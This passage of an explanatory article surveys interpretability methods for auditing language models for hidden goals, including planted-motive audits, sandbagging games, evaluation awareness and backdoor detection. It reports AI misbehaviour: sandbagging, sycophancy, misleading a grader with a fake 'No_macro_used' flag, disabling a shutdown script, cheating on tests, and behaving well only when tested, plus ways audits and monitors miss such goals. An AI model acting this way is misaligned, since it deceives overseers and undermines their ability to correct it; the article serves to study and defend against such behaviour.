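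In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of them from activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. An SAE rebuilds an activation *x* as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active (never below zero), and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the average of

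$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises every active feature, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with few of them. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

With a complete dictionary, an auditor could check every feature and perhaps show that none represented a dangerous goal. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. It would let the auditor draw a conclusion about the whole model instead of only searching for known signs. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and finding the rest with their method would take more computing power than training the model did. They also had no way to tell when a dictionary was complete.

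Even a complete list of features would not be enough if the features were unreliable. Templeton and colleagues showed for several features that strong activation meant the concept was present. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. Without that measurement, an inactive "deception" feature is little evidence that deception is absent.

The dictionaries did contain features that sounded alarming, including some that responded to sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, or biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The researchers tested several by fixing them at unusually high values. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. When they did the same with the sycophancy feature, Claude lavished praise on someone who claimed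 to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

Steering could also make the model more honest. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed it had, though it cannot forget a word on request. Strengthening either a feature for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it reveal the word.

These experiments show that the features can influence behaviour, but a model can have a deception feature without being deceptive. The biding-time feature responded to stories about people waiting for revenge, and any model trained on such stories needs some way to represent them. Forcing a feature to five times its maximum also puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself. Even a feature that becomes active without steering can have an innocent use. Templeton and colleagues found that questions about Claude itself activated features for destructive AI, and suggested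 that the model might use them to explain that its training had made it harmless.

### An audit of a planted motive

To test whether these tools can find a hidden motive, researchers have trained one into a model and given the model to an auditor. The best-known such model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained it partly on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring up recipes that include chocolate and scoring down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases. Its hidden motive is to do whatever it believes a reward model would score highly.

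*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective in the original exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successful audits of this model depended on access to its training data. They wanted to know whether an NLA could reveal the motive without it.

Both halves of the NLA start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces an activation of its own. Training minimises the average squared error:

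$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

AV stands for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor. The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards to descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The paper's NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

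This error term doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both halves on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in its use of language. They then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

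The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original audit. A typical successful run went as follows:

1. The agent talks to the target until it sees something odd, such as chocolate in a recipe that doesn't call for it.
2. It runs the NLA on activations from across the reply.
3. It finds descriptions that link the behaviour to "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
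4. It connects the oddities to this one cause and submits a report.

To succeed, a report had to establish that the target knew of its biases as a documented fact about reward models, not just list odd behaviors. Another model graded the reports. Two of the authors had first marked 22 by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the model's results agreed with theirs. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the target's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. The rule seems fair, but it makes these success rates hard to compare with older ones.

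Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, ten attempts at a 12% success rate would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports to believe.

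SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the concept that connected them. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2025 that an SAE helped agents audit the same model only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. SAEs may therefore miss concepts that are rare in their training data. The NLA was not trained on the documents either, but it began as a copy of a model that had been.

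That starting point makes the result harder to interpret, because the verbalizer might draw on its own knowledge of the Oxford study as well as on the activation it is given. The lead would be useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence that the target was using the idea when it wrote the recipe. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone looking for an unknown goal would not have earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

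NLAs also invent details. In the rabbit example, the NLA's explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Their evidence concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check against the prompt. A false claim about the model's motives could be just as plausible, but could not be checked this way.

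For that reason, the researchers use NLA text as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. This helped them trace a flaw that nobody had planted, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text suggested that the model had identified the user as a foreign speaker long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and then found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

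### Does looking inside beat asking questions?

Testing a tool on one planted motive doesn't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, favouring Russia's interests, or opposing AI regulation. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. This test is more lenient than the NLA audit, which required an explanation of the cause.

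With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and was a black-box one, in which a helper model writes many openings and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. The white-box tools, which included SAEs and steering, had mixed effects. (The benchmark did not include NLAs.)

| How the model learned its behaviour | Resistance to confessing | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
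|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | 40.2% → 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

White-box tools helped on the easiest group but made results worse on the hardest, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use them on models that hide their goals. The gain from black-box tools may not carry over to real models either, because most of it came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and a tool that makes the target write plain text suits those models especially well. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

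In one case where an SAE helped, the target was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two black-box tools still did better than the SAE, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

Agents often left useful evidence unused. Some could have the target continue plain text but had to write the openings themselves, and in two-thirds of their runs they never tried it. Other tools produced false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents also failed to turn good clues into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the known tests. The SAE showed features for competitive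 programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

A tool can also seem to reveal something internal when the model would have disclosed it if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model saw ten facts and used between one and four of them. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave false explanations, and some were not trained to explain them. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

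Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when they were true. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by roughly 3–5 percentage points when the explanations were false or missing. The best raised it from 75.0% to 79.7% for models without explanations. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into word predictions) gave no reliable gain.

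Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method measures. Gradient scores mostly reflected whether a fact mattered to the decision, while several of the other readings mostly reflected which fact it was. The ten candidate facts were already in the input and named, which gave the gradient methods an advantage they would lack in a search for an unknown goal.

All of these tests used a model that did have something to find. A real auditor also has to avoid accusing harmless models, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two teams. A red team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three that had odd but harmless habits. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and accusing all three harmless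 ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. One game with five models can't establish an error rate, but it shows that harmless quirks can easily mislead an investigator.

A deception probe gave high readings on the sandbagger that the blue team missed in the first round, but the team didn't trust the probe, partly because it also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. They found some suspicious features in the sandbaggers, including one for acknowledging possible errors. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have taken as a sign of sandbagging, although that model had refused nothing.

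Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers on that test. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they cannot confirm it.

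## Deciding what a clean inspection proves

An audit of a real model usually ends without finding a hidden goal. The model may not have one, or the auditors may have missed it. Behavioural tests can't rule out a miss, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. Inspecting the model's internals can't rule it out either, because nobody can yet explain most of what a large model computes.

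### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Auditors can find stated awareness by reading what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with their NLAs, which turn activations into text. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in the example they show, it never mentioned a test. However, the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

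To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated NLA text for each token, and had a language model judge whether the text referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its texts did. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion.

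Nobody can look up what the model really believed. The researchers therefore checked whether the readings moved when the belief should have moved:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA found awareness more often in evaluation transcripts than in conversations with actual users.
- They steered the model. Adding a direction that stands for "this is a test" to its activations raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
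- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The readings fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks support comparisons between tests, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean there was a 20% chance that the model thought it was being tested. The rule that one token in 50 is enough to flag a transcript is arbitrary. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false reading, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 500 would flag about 39%. The method can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage in which the model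 said it was being tested.

A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. An earlier audit, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, came closer to showing an effect on behaviour. James Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) summarises the figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, and said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model voiced suspicion less often, and steering away from some directions raised the rate of harmful actions to 8–9%, although the rate stayed between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

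The original score of zero therefore overstated how well the model would behave if it did not suspect a test. This doesn't show that the model was hiding a goal. Anthropic thought that noticing the test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time.

Inspection can also suggest a motive for behavior auditors can already see. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway, as anyone reading the script could see, and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's text described reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

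In another case, a closer look made suspicious behaviour seem less serious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA's text mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then traced which features influenced the answer, and found that the model had worked out the sum before it called the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

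### What developers rely on at release

These audits show that interpretability can change how a developer reads its own safety tests, but releases that depended on interpretability are harder to find. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the main evidence for safety is an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before release.

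Anthropic recently raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment because of what its models did. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating from "very low" to "low", which the company attributed to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later.

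Evaluation awareness has become more of a problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. To compensate, it uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

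Other developers have relied on text and behaviour too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it used a monitor that read the model's written reasoning to estimate how often the model deceived users. In its safety reports that year, Google tested whether Gemini had abilities that a scheming model would need, such as acting without being noticed. After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also drew mainly on text, about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages, rather than on activations.

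### Proving that something is absent

A developer could require an internal inspection before releasing a model. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that an inspection that finds nothing could not give high confidence that the model is safe. He had once believed it could, and many people find his earlier reasoning convincing. He thought that a clever model can fake its answers, but that faking the computation that produces them should be much harder.

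Nanda accepts that behaviour is weak evidence about a deceptive model, but objects that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Superposition makes activations hard to separate into concepts, and every current tool leaves some of the activation unexplained or describes it wrongly. An auditor can find evidence for a particular deceptive mechanism, but to rule out all of them, the auditor would have to know that the tools had missed nothing important. Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

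One proposal is to discard whatever part of a model researchers can't explain. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the last 0.1%. A sceptic replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't capture, for instance in the exact strength of a feature. He also worried about how thousands of individually harmless rules of thumb might combine.

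A rough calculation shows how little a clean result proves when a tool often misses. Say an auditor puts the chance of a hidden motive at 10%. In the audit of the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues built, agents with an NLA but no training data found the planted motive in at most 15% of runs. Assume that such an audit never accuses a harmless model. After one run finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is

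$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

so it has fallen from 10% to 8.6%. A tool that caught 90% of hidden motives would have lowered it to 1.1%. The difficulty is that researchers measure these rates on goals they planted themselves, and nobody knows the rate for a goal that arose in ordinary training.

Nanda still wants developers to use inspection as one safeguard among several, because a weak method is useful if it catches things the others miss. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and inspection misses 60%, the two together miss 12% if their failures are independent, but still miss 20% if inspection catches only models that the tests already catch. He also accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might produce a breakthrough he can't foresee.

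His position had changed a good deal. In 2022 he published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. One was auditing for deception, which he thought plausible even if researchers could only look at random parts of a model and identify features or circuits there. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he called the hope of completely reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception narrow.

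Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning whether this made them useful. On practical tasks, the autoencoders helped researchers who had no idea what was going on inside a model, but probes and simple steering were better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. Nanda wanted more work like that on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting one crude direction had repaired a safety test. His team now chooses problems it can measure on current models and tries the simplest method first.

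Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning, without inspecting its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers found from its reasoning that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Some researchers saw the change of course as giving up on a real solution to misalignment. Nanda's team replied that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed and some people should pursue it, but that the field had put too much effort into it.

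### Flagging behaviour with an unfamiliar cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the vault puzzle, has tried to avoid requiring people to understand the whole model. In mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022, an algorithm first finds an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on a set of trusted inputs. When a new input arrives, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

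Imagine a bank's model that scores loan applications and approves any score above 5. It computes

$$s = e + 10t$$

where *e* is the evidence that the applicant can repay, and *t* is 1 if the application contains a secret phrase and 0 otherwise. The second term is a backdoor. None of the bank's trusted applications contains the phrase, so the explanation for every approval is that *e* was above 5. Then someone with *e* = 1 includes the phrase. The score is 11 and the model approves the loan. The approval itself looks ordinary, but the explanation predicted a rejection, so the detector flags it. Nobody had to know about the phrase beforehand or recognise that the loan was a bad one.

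A strict mathematical proof of why a real network behaves as it does would be far too long. ARC hopes to use heuristic explanations instead, which resemble proofs but may assume that two things are unrelated until someone shows a connection. Suppose a network fails only when parts A and B are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If A and B are assumed to be unrelated, the estimated failure rate is 0.01%. If someone shows that one earlier part switches on both, the estimate rises to 1%. Such an explanation can be wrong, but it improves as people or algorithms add connections, and no human has to be able to read it.

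The method could in principle catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model behaves well on trusted inputs because it expects its overseers to correct it otherwise. When it defects, its behaviour has a different cause, which the detector should flag even if nobody had understood the original motive. But the alarm would come only at that moment, so the detector would have to run during use and could not be used to certify the model in advance. It would also have to separate suspicious causes from harmless new ones. If *t* in the bank's model marked a new kind of income certificate, the detector would raise the same alarm.

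ARC is still a long way from applying this to a language model. In late 2025 its researchers were working on the more basic problem of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. In early 2026 ARC published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as a challenge, because its own researchers could not yet fully explain many of them.

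### Trojans as a test with a known answer

Backdoors, also called trojans, are useful for testing inspection tools because whoever planted one knows what the tools should find. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, urged researchers to use them this way. He complained that interpretability researchers often worked on toy problems and judged explanations by whether they seemed convincing, and that they rarely compared their tools with simpler ones. He argued that a useful tool should help an engineer find or fix something.

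Casper and colleagues built a benchmark for this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, some triggered by a small patch, some by a visual style and some by an ordinary object in the picture. One group of tools they tested highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. Even when given images that contained the trigger, most of these tools located it no better than very simple baselines.

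A second group of tools generates images that strongly activate a chosen output, so it can in principle reveal a trigger that nobody has seen. The researchers showed these images to people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, people chose correctly less than half the time. An entry in a public competition in 2024 set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers, including Casper, reported that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard.

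Other scanners have done better on the trojans they were designed for. One from 2019, which stimulates neurons and checks for suspicious changes in the output, detected about 90% of them. But in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's outputs will find. For some simple kinds of network, efficient tests can't find the backdoor even with full access to the weights.

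Casper thought that trojans and deceptive alignment pose much the same problem to an engineer, since in both cases rare conditions set off bad behaviour that ordinary testing misses. The resemblance is only partial, because a goal that arose in training should be harder to isolate than a planted trojan. A trojan usually links one trigger to one response, and it can be a shortcut separate from the rest of the network. A goal that arose in training would probably draw on the same knowledge and planning that the model uses for honest work, and its trigger might be a judgement, such as "nobody is checking this", instead of a phrase or an image patch.

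In another respect, a hidden goal might be easier to find than a trojan, because no cryptographer would have designed it to be undetectable. There is little reason to trust tools that fail on simple trojans to find hidden goals, but success on trojans would not settle whether they can.

### Whether detection would be enough

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that other methods work better against deception, even if inspection improves. Segerie thinks the danger lies in what a whole system can do, which a list of its features won't reveal. Some of the reasoning may even happen outside the network, as when a model looks up instructions and follows them.

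Segerie also repeats Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while auditors examine it, just as a factory-cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. He prefers to look for conditions that deception requires, such as long-term goals and awareness of being in training, and he recommends checking a model's answers for consistency and studying models deliberately made deceptive. If a company does discover deception, he expects ordinary prompting to have contributed more than interpretability.

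Later evidence partly supports Segerie. The most effective tool in AuditBench used only text. But developers train commercial chatbots much more heavily than test models to sound friendly and harmless, so a commercial model's descriptions of itself may be less revealing than these experiments suggest. In the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, inspection also contributed to one of Segerie's alternatives, which included having developers monitor models for awareness of being tested.

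Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that discovering that a model of moderate ability is planning to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a more powerful model that has no such plan. If one company stops, a competitor may continue. He also warned against using a detector of such plans in training, because this favours plans the detector misses.

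The usual reply is that detection gives people a reason to act. Developers could discard the model, look for the training data that caused the problem, or show the evidence to governments and competitors. Yudkowsky's objection still applies if developers can't find the cause or if others ignore the warning. Some researchers doubt that evidence from activations would persuade anyone who hadn't also seen the model misbehave.

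In its 2024 strategy, MIRI also judged that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, and it turned to campaigning for an international halt to frontier AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that time is short but is far more hopeful about the research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compares asking a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing many kinds of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor might. Yudkowsky's warning would apply if they kept treating a model until its scan looked clean.

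Amodei strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before the scan was ready. To gain time, he proposed more research, disclosure rules for companies, and export controls that would give democracies a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

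Since Amodei wrote, NLAs have given auditors readable hypotheses about frontier models, which they lacked before. In 2026, Goodfire claimed that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. As Henry notes, the company describes its figures as coming from "preliminary audits", and its one example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked part. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data still missed the planted motive in most runs, and the model they audited was much smaller than those Anthropic now sells. Reliably detecting most problems by 2027 would require a very large improvement in little more than a year.
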